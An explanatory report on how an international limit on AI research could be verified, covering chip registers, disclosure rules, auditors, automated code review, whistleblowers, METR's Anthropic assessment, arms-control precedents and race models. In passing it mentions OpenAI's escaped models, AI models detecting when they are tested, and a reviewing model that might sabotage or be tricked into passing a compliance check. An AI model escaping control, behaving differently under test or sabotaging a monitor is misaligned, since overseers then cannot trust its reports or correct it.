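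If every new chip goes to a monitored site, a secret project can use only chips that were already missing when the treaty began, and those will gradually wear out. But every untracked chip sold before then could add to the hidden stock. A register of new chips is therefore more urgent than better monitoring devices. Inspectors can return to a known data centre later with better equipment, but they may never find a chip that left the factory without a record.

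## Does disclosure reveal what matters?

A chip register can show where the world's AI computers are, but not whether anyone is using them for banned research. To learn that, inspectors depend largely on disclosure, the information developers and states give about their own work, by choice or because a rule requires it.

Disclosure can support a limit even when some people lie. A company that has stopped its research can show evidence of this to rivals who might otherwise carry on. If a company continues in secret, it has to make false statements, and a law can punish those in their own right. Nobody has a precise definition of restricted research, so a prosecutor might never convince a court that a new training method would have significantly advanced AI towards superintelligence. The prosecutor could more easily show that a manager had signed a statement denying an experiment that appears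 in the company's own logs. Disclosure rules can also give insiders a safe way to report work that their employer or government is hiding.

### Checks on declared organisations

Scher expects a treaty to make high-risk organisations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, declare themselves to inspectors and accept monitoring.

Researchers at these organisations could register their plans before starting work, and software could screen most plans quickly. Registration would mainly prevent accidents. It would also remove an excuse, because anyone caught doing banned research would either have an inspector's mistaken approval or have deliberately avoided registration. American review boards already check studies on human subjects in advance.

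Inspectors could also review papers and code before publication, so that a discovery in a legal laboratory doesn't reach a hidden one. American law has strict precedents for this. It treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of some patent applications. AI researchers often work in public code repositories, and those in sensitive fields would have to stop. Inspectors would learn nothing from this review about work that a company never meant to publish.

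A cheaper option is signed attestations, in which at least five employees from different divisions would periodically declare that their organisation was neither doing nor planning restricted research. The model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires American chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher thinks attestations would fail against a highly competent cheat. Such a company could choose employees who knew nothing about the project and would sign in good faith.

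Resident auditors would be harder to deceive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. AI auditors would have a harder job, since a researcher can work out an idea without touching any equipment. Scher would therefore consider monitoring software on work devices and, if necessary, secure offices where researchers can't bring their phones. A milder alternative is to make companies keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and hand them over on request. Digital signatures could stop a company from rewriting these records later, but not from leaving something out.

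In automated code review, an AI system would read an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and flag possible violations. Scher considers automated methods the best way to monitor declared organisations. These methods would include software that reads what users and AI models write, to catch models doing restricted research themselves.

A separate review of the training code on monitored clusters could catch a hidden laboratory when it tried to use a new method at scale. Inspectors would also need proof that the code they reviewed was the code the chips had run.

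| Check | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering research plans | Banned work that researchers propose openly | Results are hard to predict | Usable once the rules are clear |
| Review before publication | Banned methods in papers and code | Misses unpublished work | Usable once the rules are clear |
| Signed attestations | Who vouched for the organisation | People can lie or know nothing | Usable now |
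| Resident auditors | Daily work inside the organisation | Auditors may see valuable secrets | Usable now |
| Automated code review | Banned methods in the code it reads | Someone may withhold code or fool the software | Needs development |
| Checks on monitored training | Unknown methods in large runs | Misses training on hidden chips | Needs development |

Inspectors who see little of a company's work could still test its models. If limits on both chips and research were working, models should stop improving, so an unexplained jump in ability would suggest a violation. It wouldn't prove one, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A project that keeps its models to itself would also escape this check.

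All these checks start from a list of organisations. They could work well on a law-abiding company that might otherwise gradually exceed the limits. But a military laboratory that its government never declares won't have to register plans or sign anything.

### What the law already requires

Current AI laws require much less than this. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks they find in using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks, but companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require independent audits, but California and New York do not.

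A shorter deadline is useful if other companies or the authorities can still respond to the incident. In 15 days, a group of AI agents could do a lot of damage elsewhere. However, the definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. In California, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's escaped models hurt nobody, so that incident would count only under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the incident meets that definition.

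California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule comes closest to punishing lying separately from the research itself. But the penalties are small. California and New York can each fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, about the price of 32 H100 GPUs.

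These duties mostly concern accidents and safety plans. A company could comply fully without disclosing that it had invented a training method ten times as efficient as the old one. IFP also wants companies and industry bodies to publish information about trends in the automation of AI research, which would help governments judge whether a research limit was necessary or working.

### Whistleblowers

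Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects and thinks that they and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective. A hidden data centre may look like a warehouse from outside, but someone who works there can give inspectors the address, which spares them from searching hundreds of other buildings. A reporting scheme is also easy to set up and intrudes on few people. Scher sees little risk of a government using it for repression, but more risk with software that monitors researchers' devices.

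The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows about a project has the same small chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The table uses two invented rates.

| People who know | Chance of a report within a year, at 1% each | Chance at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 150 | 78% | 14% |
| 500 | Over 99% | 39% |

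The middle row is a plausible size for an expert team. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It cites David Luan, who said as head of Amazon's AGI laboratory that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a frontier model's computing budget. A real project would also need technicians, guards and accountants, but it could hide its purpose from most of them. A government could also choose loyal staff and frighten them all with one arrest, so the chances wouldn't be independent. Automated AI research could move a project from the bottom row of the table to the top.

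Rewards and protection could lead more insiders to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects from the offenders they report. It also accepts anonymous tips and protects informants against retaliation. Scher reports that the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 and calls its program a direct model for AI. At the same rates, an informant whose evidence led to a $500 million penalty could receive $50 million to $150 million, enough to replace the earnings from a career at a leading AI company.

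That arrangement works better against private companies than against states. If a government runs the secret project, nobody is likely to collect a fine from it, so the treaty's members would have to fund the reward themselves. The informant would also need to leave the country, so Scher suggests promising asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Leaders could help by announcing that secret AI work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order helps only if the leader wants to receive the reports, which a leader who approved the secret project would not.

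Existing whistleblower protections are narrower. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role would have to rely on more general employment law. In the EU, the AI Act extends general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

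No current law bans any kind of AI research, so none specifically protects people who report it. A limit on research would need its own clause to protect whistleblowers, covering every employee and contractor. The clause would also have to override secrecy laws, because otherwise someone could go to prison for revealing a classified project that violated the treaty.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

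A dispute at OpenAI in October showed how hard it can be to distinguish reporting a concern from leaking a secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

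OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reason.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. By Korbak's account, OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the three say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

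In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site. They write that their conduct fitted the working norms of the time, and that former colleagues are now afraid to work with outsiders as they used to.

Public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. They could both be partly true, since an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something the company hasn't cleared. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, particularly of methods that could help a hidden project. But whichever account is right, if employees can't tell which conversations might get them fired, the cautious ones will say less and evaluators will learn less from interviews.

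California's law might not have helped. It protects reports made to public authorities or within the company, but doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients. Any limit that relies on embedded evaluators should therefore protect employees who answer the evaluators' questions, and specify in advance what those employees must withhold.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn with a company's cooperation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though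 Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. The models still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

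The published evidence supports a wide range of estimates. On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that older figures for Anthropic's models were too low, which would exaggerate the recent gains. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

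Much of METR's other evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are largely the facts a government would need to set or enforce a limit on research.

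Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of which methods had worked would help its competitors and any hidden project. Full publication could therefore undermine the limit it was meant to support. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even with full access.

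In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. Mowshowitz also points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had hardly accelerated, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models make that much harder to argue. A limit that relied on tests of public products would therefore have missed much of the change. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, and backs a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

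METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. The company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, which would have been the most important fact under a rule that took effect at that level.

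METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Anthropic let METR publish both criticisms, which counts in favour of its approach to disclosure.

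Still, Anthropic controlled what METR could check. Midway through the autumn assessment, it dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. IFP's conditional limit would depend on this kind of check, because it would have companies move chips out of dangerous research. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop the examination, but a regulator couldn't let a company make that choice.

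The terms may have improved since then. When Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR in October, it said that it could not veto publication and could demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. But the November assessment gave Anthropic the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, perhaps because that work began before Anthropic announced its new terms.

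METR also depends on companies to grant it access again, and acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One member of its team discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A public inspectorate would have similar problems with staff who hoped to work for the companies they inspected, but no company could refuse it access.

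### Why states may refuse to open up

Anthropic withheld evidence from competitors in its own industry, and governments have stronger reasons to withhold it from a military rival. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. A state will accept a limit only if it can see whether its rival is cheating, but the access it needs can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating without endangering the side being inspected. Sometimes no level of openness does both, even though both sides would be better off with the limit.

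Suppose, on an invented scale, that the United States needs seven units of information to trust that China is complying. Its satellites supply three, so China has to provide four. The two countries can make a deal if China can safely reveal five units, but not if it can safely reveal only two, however sincerely it means to comply. Better satellites or a lower standard of proof would reduce the amount China has to reveal.

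*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI and begins with a nuclear example. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. An underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph, but inspectors sent to check could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

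The difficulty also depends on the technology. Daley cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missiles in fixed silos with biological weapons. A silo is large and has little civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and an inspector who examines one may learn a company's trade secrets. AI data centres are as visible as silos, but their chips, like fermenters, can do both civilian and military work. An inspector who learns enough to rule out banned training might also learn how quickly a country can bring computers together for military work, or which sites matter most to its armed forces.

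AI research is a harder case than the data centres, because the training method that an inspector has to read is itself the secret.

The harm from this exposure depends on the kind of limit. Under a slowdown, companies continue to compete, and a leaked method could put a rival ahead within weeks. Under a complete halt, law-abiding rivals couldn't use the method to train a better model, so it would be worth less to them. But it would be worth more to a covert project, which couldn't get help from open research, so a spy among the inspectors would do more damage than under a slowdown.

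Daley considers a less demanding bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them, without having to stop. This needs less information than a research ban, and both sides might value the warning. But a country that expected a decisive advantage from a small lead would have little reason to give warning of its own runs.

Politics can widen the gap. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but they tended to assume the conditions most favourable to a cheat. Critics of an AI treaty could likewise assume a small hidden cluster and an undiscovered training method. Negotiators would then have to demand more intrusive inspections, and the inspected state would fear spying more and offer less.

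### Checks that release only a verdict

One proposed solution is to have a computer check the secret work, so that inspectors learn only whether it complies. An AI company might load its code onto a sealed computer that both governments had examined. A program there would search the code for banned methods and report either that it found none or that a person needed to investigate. Scher's automated code review could work this way.

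Daley argues that the inspected country must also be able to check what the system collected, kept and released. Otherwise the country has to trust a promise that inspectors will ignore everything else they see. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

Even one-word verdicts can leak information if a rival can ask for many of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among about a million. An inspector who could choose the questions might gradually work out how a model was built. The questions would therefore have to be few and agreed in advance, but a short fixed list is also easier for a cheat to prepare for. A rival could also combine the verdicts with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, and reanalyse the old data once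 it had better AI.

False alarms would reveal more confidential information. Suppose a company makes 10,000 code changes a week and the reviewer wrongly flags one in a thousand. Human inspectors would then have to look at ten innocent changes a week, about 520 a year, and some would contain valuable secrets. A less sensitive reviewer would protect the company's secrets better but miss more violations.

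The reviewer also has to see all the relevant code and judge it correctly. Scher worries about both, since a company could leave a project out, disguise it as something harmless, or trick the reviewing model the way users trick chatbots. The model might also sabotage the check. The check's designers would also have to come up with a workable definition of restricted research. A narrower question, such as whether a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, suits this kind of check much better because it has a definite answer.

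A verdict alone might also fail to persuade anyone. If the machine reported a violation, the accused country could blame a software fault, and the accuser would have no evidence to show its allies. METR's assessment had a similar weakness. People who trusted METR learned a lot from it, but others couldn't examine the evidence for themselves. The United States and China have no evaluator that both trust that much. They could each install a reviewer on the same sealed machine and call in inspectors if either reviewer raised an alarm, but this would increase the number of false alarms.

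If the verdict comes after a banned model has finished training, someone may already have copied the model. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious results, and penalties agreed in advance.

Scientists could start testing such systems before governments agree on a treaty. An international group of experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. Daley thinks that is too slow for AI and proposes short trials, perhaps unofficial at first, in which agencies, companies and independent scientists measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

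## Does a limit that some evade still reduce the danger?

Even very good checks would miss some hidden work, so somebody would probably get away with breaking a limit on AI research. This alone doesn't show that the limit would be useless, or that it would do harm by holding back only the people who obey it, though opponents often conclude one or the other. Many people cheat on their taxes, and governments still collect most of the money due. But evasion may do more damage to a limit on AI research than to a tax, because one hidden project that built a superintelligence could undo everything the limit had achieved.

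Governments have restricted research before, and the restrictions that people evaded had very different results.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug business. Biopreparat's tens of thousands of staff worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus at dozens of sites.

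In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit, but they never got into the military laboratories, and the visits soon stopped. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspections.

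This history is a reason to worry about relying on whistleblowers. If only 1,000 of Biopreparat's staff understood its purpose, one senior defector in about 15 years is a rate of roughly 0.007% per person per year. A rate of 0.1% would have produced an average of one defector a year. The Soviet Union guarded its borders and treated defection as treason, so the rate would probably be higher in a freer country.

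A secret state AI project could resemble Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. Its equipment would have civilian uses, as fermenters do, and its leaders might assume that their rivals were cheating too. An accident could also kill outsiders who had never heard of the project. But Biopreparat needed a huge staff, while an AI project might need a few hundred people now and far fewer once AI systems can do the research. The Soviet lead in biological weapons also didn't let Moscow dominate other countries. Those that kept their word lost little, and they had two decades to discover the violation. They might not have that long if a secret project built a superintelligence.

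The convention probably still reduced the danger somewhat, because most members seem to have obeyed it. A smaller but more encouraging example is the voluntary pause in some kinds of genetic engineering that American biologists called for in 1974. Soviet scientists continued such experiments, but the pause reduced the total amount of work while researchers drew up safety rules, which they agreed on at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. The pause achieved its purpose even though not everyone obeyed it, because it was short and its aim was modest.

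### Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq declared, most of it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. During the 1980s Iraq secretly built equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work went on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no right to enter.

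The programme was exposed only because of the war over Kuwait. After Iraq's defeat, the United Nations Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to give up its nuclear weapons work and let inspectors go anywhere. That June, inspectors photographed lorries taking enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September they found documents about bomb design.

The shock led governments to strengthen the inspections. Since 1997, countries have been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare many more buildings and activities. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. With some qualifications, they can also take environmental samples anywhere in the country. These samples can reveal traces of uranium long after the equipment is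 gone.

Baker finds that the older inspections missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. No country is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while an Additional Protocol was in force, but that record is short and has hardly been tested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon under a protocol, and inspectors found traces of undeclared work at three sites there.

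The treaty as a whole has worked much better than its early inspections did. Seven members without nuclear weapons tried to get them, but by Baker's account none succeeded while still a member. (North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb.) Cheating was common enough to embarrass the inspectors, but the states that cheated needed years to make the material for a bomb, and their programmes ended or were discovered before they had a weapon.

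Inspectors who visit only declared sites would miss hidden data centres, just as they missed Iraq's secret buildings. But unlike uranium, a new training method is neither rare nor radioactive, and swabbing a wall won't show that somebody tested one. Even in the nuclear case, the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, and Baker considers those tips irreplaceable.

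Baker nevertheless draws a hopeful lesson for treaties on AI training runs that need thousands of specialised chips. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so governments could start with an incomplete system for AI, as long as it gave them the powers and experience to close the gaps quickly once they had the will. This is a good argument for adopting an imperfect limit early, but it depends on surviving the first failure, and the new nuclear protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq.

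### American restrictions on cryptography

In 1954 the United States put cryptography, the science of secret codes, in the same legal category as tanks and missiles. Exporting it without permission was a federal crime. The restrictions worked while governments did most of the research, but by the 1960s banks and other companies needed codes too.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out a practical version, RSA, the next year. A National Security Agency employee warned an engineers' professional society that publishing such work could break the export rules, but the researchers published anyway.

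Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found essentially the same encryption method as RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but American academics found it independently four years after Cocks did. A secret AI project might likewise keep its methods from leaking and still see them appear in a public paper. Under a ban, the reverse matters more, since a hidden group could rediscover something that a law-abiding laboratory had agreed to suppress.

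American officials kept trying to control encryption as it spread. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread across the internet, and activists printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but let the police decode them with a court order. The administration abandoned the plan in 1996 after fierce opposition. The same year, a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program. The government dropped most of its remaining export restrictions in 2000.

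The restrictions did lead American companies to sell weaker encryption abroad for years, which presumably helped American spies. But the restrictions also did lasting harm. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old, deliberately weakened encryption.

Cryptography is a good precedent for a limit on ideas alone. A training method, like an encryption algorithm, may fit in a few pages and have enormous commercial value. An American ban on publishing AI methods would probably face the same free-speech objection, which the Supreme Court has never settled. But any home computer can run strong encryption, while using a better method to train frontier models still takes thousands of chips. The United States also acted mostly alone, and researchers in other countries could legally continue. The case is therefore weak evidence against a treaty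 that controls chips as well as ideas.

### How much slower would evaders go?

A law can reduce research even if it can't stop all of it. Scher guesses that under an international ban, total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Most people and companies obey the law, investors would avoid an illegal business, and the work would probably carry a stigma. Scher calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban. No survey or experiment supports it, and it isn't a prediction about any one determined state.

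How much a limit slows progress depends on how research speed varies with effort. If the two are proportional, cutting effort to 5% makes research 20 times slower, so progress that would have taken two years takes 40. But if speed follows the square root of effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work, 5% of the effort gives 22% of the speed, and the same progress takes about nine years.

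| Effort that remains | Time for two years of progress, if speed is proportional to effort | If speed follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 years | 6 years |
| 5% | 40 years | 9 years |
| 1% | 200 years | 20 years |

Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth, but even the less favourable one shows a large delay. A research ban that some people evade would also make limits on chips last much longer. If algorithms improve threefold a year without a ban, then after ten years the same chips can do what would take almost 60,000 times as many today. If a ban leaves 5% of the research effort and the square-root rule holds, the gain over ten years is about twelvefold. A government could plausibly keep adjusting a computation threshold to match a twelvefold gain, but a 60,000-fold gain would make the threshold meaningless.

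The same slowdown would apply to an evader trying to catch up with a leader who had stopped. If algorithms improved at 22% of their recent pace, an evader with a tenth of the leader's computation would need about ten years to catch up, instead of the roughly two years Carlsmith calculated.

These figures treat the remaining 5% as one research community whose members share their results, which hidden groups mostly couldn't do. If ten equal groups worked in isolation, each would have 0.5% of the original effort, and under the square-root rule each would need 28 years to make two years of progress. A single state project with the whole 5% would avoid this problem and could also choose the best people. Counting people could understate the effort of either kind of project, because AI systems may multiply what each person can do. If automation made every remaining researcher 20 times as productive,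 and the project had enough chips for their experiments, 5% of the staff would do as much as the entire field did before the ban.

### How long must a project stay hidden?

A slower project also gives inspectors more time to find it. Suppose that governments have a 20% chance of detecting a given project each year, whatever happened in earlier years. They would catch about 67% of projects that take five years (1 − 0.8^5), but only 20% of projects that take one year.

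| Chance of detection each year | One-year project | Five-year project | Nine-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 37% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99% |

Faster automated research would therefore weaken a limit even if inspectors remained as effective. If AI systems turned a five-year project into a one-year project, governments would need a 67% yearly chance of detection to catch as many projects as before. Their yearly chance might be below 20%, because a smaller team is less likely to leak.

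Assuming a constant yearly chance of detection is also optimistic. Some projects are careless and others are nearly impossible to find, so those that survive the first few years will mostly be the hard-to-find ones. Suppose half of all projects have a 40% chance of detection each year and the other half have none. The average in the first year is still 20%, but after five years governments have caught 46% of projects, instead of the 67% they would have caught if every project had a 20% chance each year.

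Cheats will also look for the weakest check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report by Baker and four colleagues, points out that a verification system is roughly as good as its least reliable part. If inspectors would catch 90% of banned work in declared data centres but only 20% in hidden ones, a sensible cheat will use a hidden one. Raising the detection rate in declared centres to 95% would then achieve almost nothing.

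An example with invented figures can show when an evaded limit does more harm than good. Suppose an unrestricted race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Under a limit, one hidden project tries to build the same system, and because it is less careful, it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finishes. Governments have a 20% chance of finding the project each year, and they stop it if they do.

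- If the hidden project needs nine years, it has a 13% chance of finishing, so the risk of catastrophe falls from 20% to about 7%.
- If it needs one year, it has an 80% chance of finishing, and the risk rises to 40%.

The break-even point is about four years. With three hidden projects instead of one, even nine-year projects would bring the risk back up to about 18%. The calculation leaves out what alignment researchers could achieve in the meantime, which would strengthen the case for the limit. It also assumes that governments always stop the projects they find, which they may not. Still, people who expect a ban to push AI research underground and people who expect it to buy time could both be right, about projects of different lengths.

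### When information makes a race more dangerous

Governments would learn about their rivals' progress while enforcing a limit, which could itself be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model assumes that the first such AI would be transformative, so every team wants to finish first, and that a team can go faster by neglecting safety.

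Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

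Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*μ*. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team would have won one time in *n* anyway and now runs a slightly higher risk when it does. The gain equals the cost at

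s = μ / (en)

unless this is more than 1, in which case every team is completely safe. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A large *μ* raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader bases its safety level *s* only on the gap Δ between itself and the second team. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the second team gains nothing by taking more risks to overtake it. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A close race is very dangerous, and both teams know that it is close. In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take fewer precautions to make up for their weakness.

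The table applies the formulas from the paper to four examples.

| Example | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The percentages are the chance of a disaster. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous, but in the last row, where enmity is low and capability matters little, it is safer than each team knowing only about itself.

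In the model, fewer competitors usually means less danger, which is one reason to support limits. A ban that cut the number of teams from five to two would reduce the danger in the first two rows of the table, whatever the teams knew. But the model gives every team the same preferences, so it can't represent a ban that removes careful teams and leaves reckless ones.

It also doesn't let any team stop. If rivals fully obeyed a limit, a team would learn that they had shut down their projects, which is very different from learning that a rival is two months behind. Teams would often get that second kind of news in a slowdown where companies keep competing and evaluators publish their scores. The most dangerous discovery might be a hidden project that is nearly level with everyone else, because it would give other countries a reason to restart and hurry. Armstrong and colleagues add that a drawback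 of secrecy is that it makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that every country will want to race. In one example, a country that builds a superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of human extinction. If its rival gets there first, the risk is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. A country that expects its rival to rush may do best to rush too, but if it expects restraint, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk for the sake of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, where, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint can last without enforcement.

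The example can also show how strongly a country could suspect its rival of cheating and still have reason to hold back. Suppose a country values a future it leads at 1, one its rival leads at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. With Carlsmith's risk figures, the country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 54% likely to be cheating. Different values would change that threshold a lot. A leader who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible would rush whatever the rival did, and Carlsmith acknowledges that such leaders may exist.

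### After a violation comes to light

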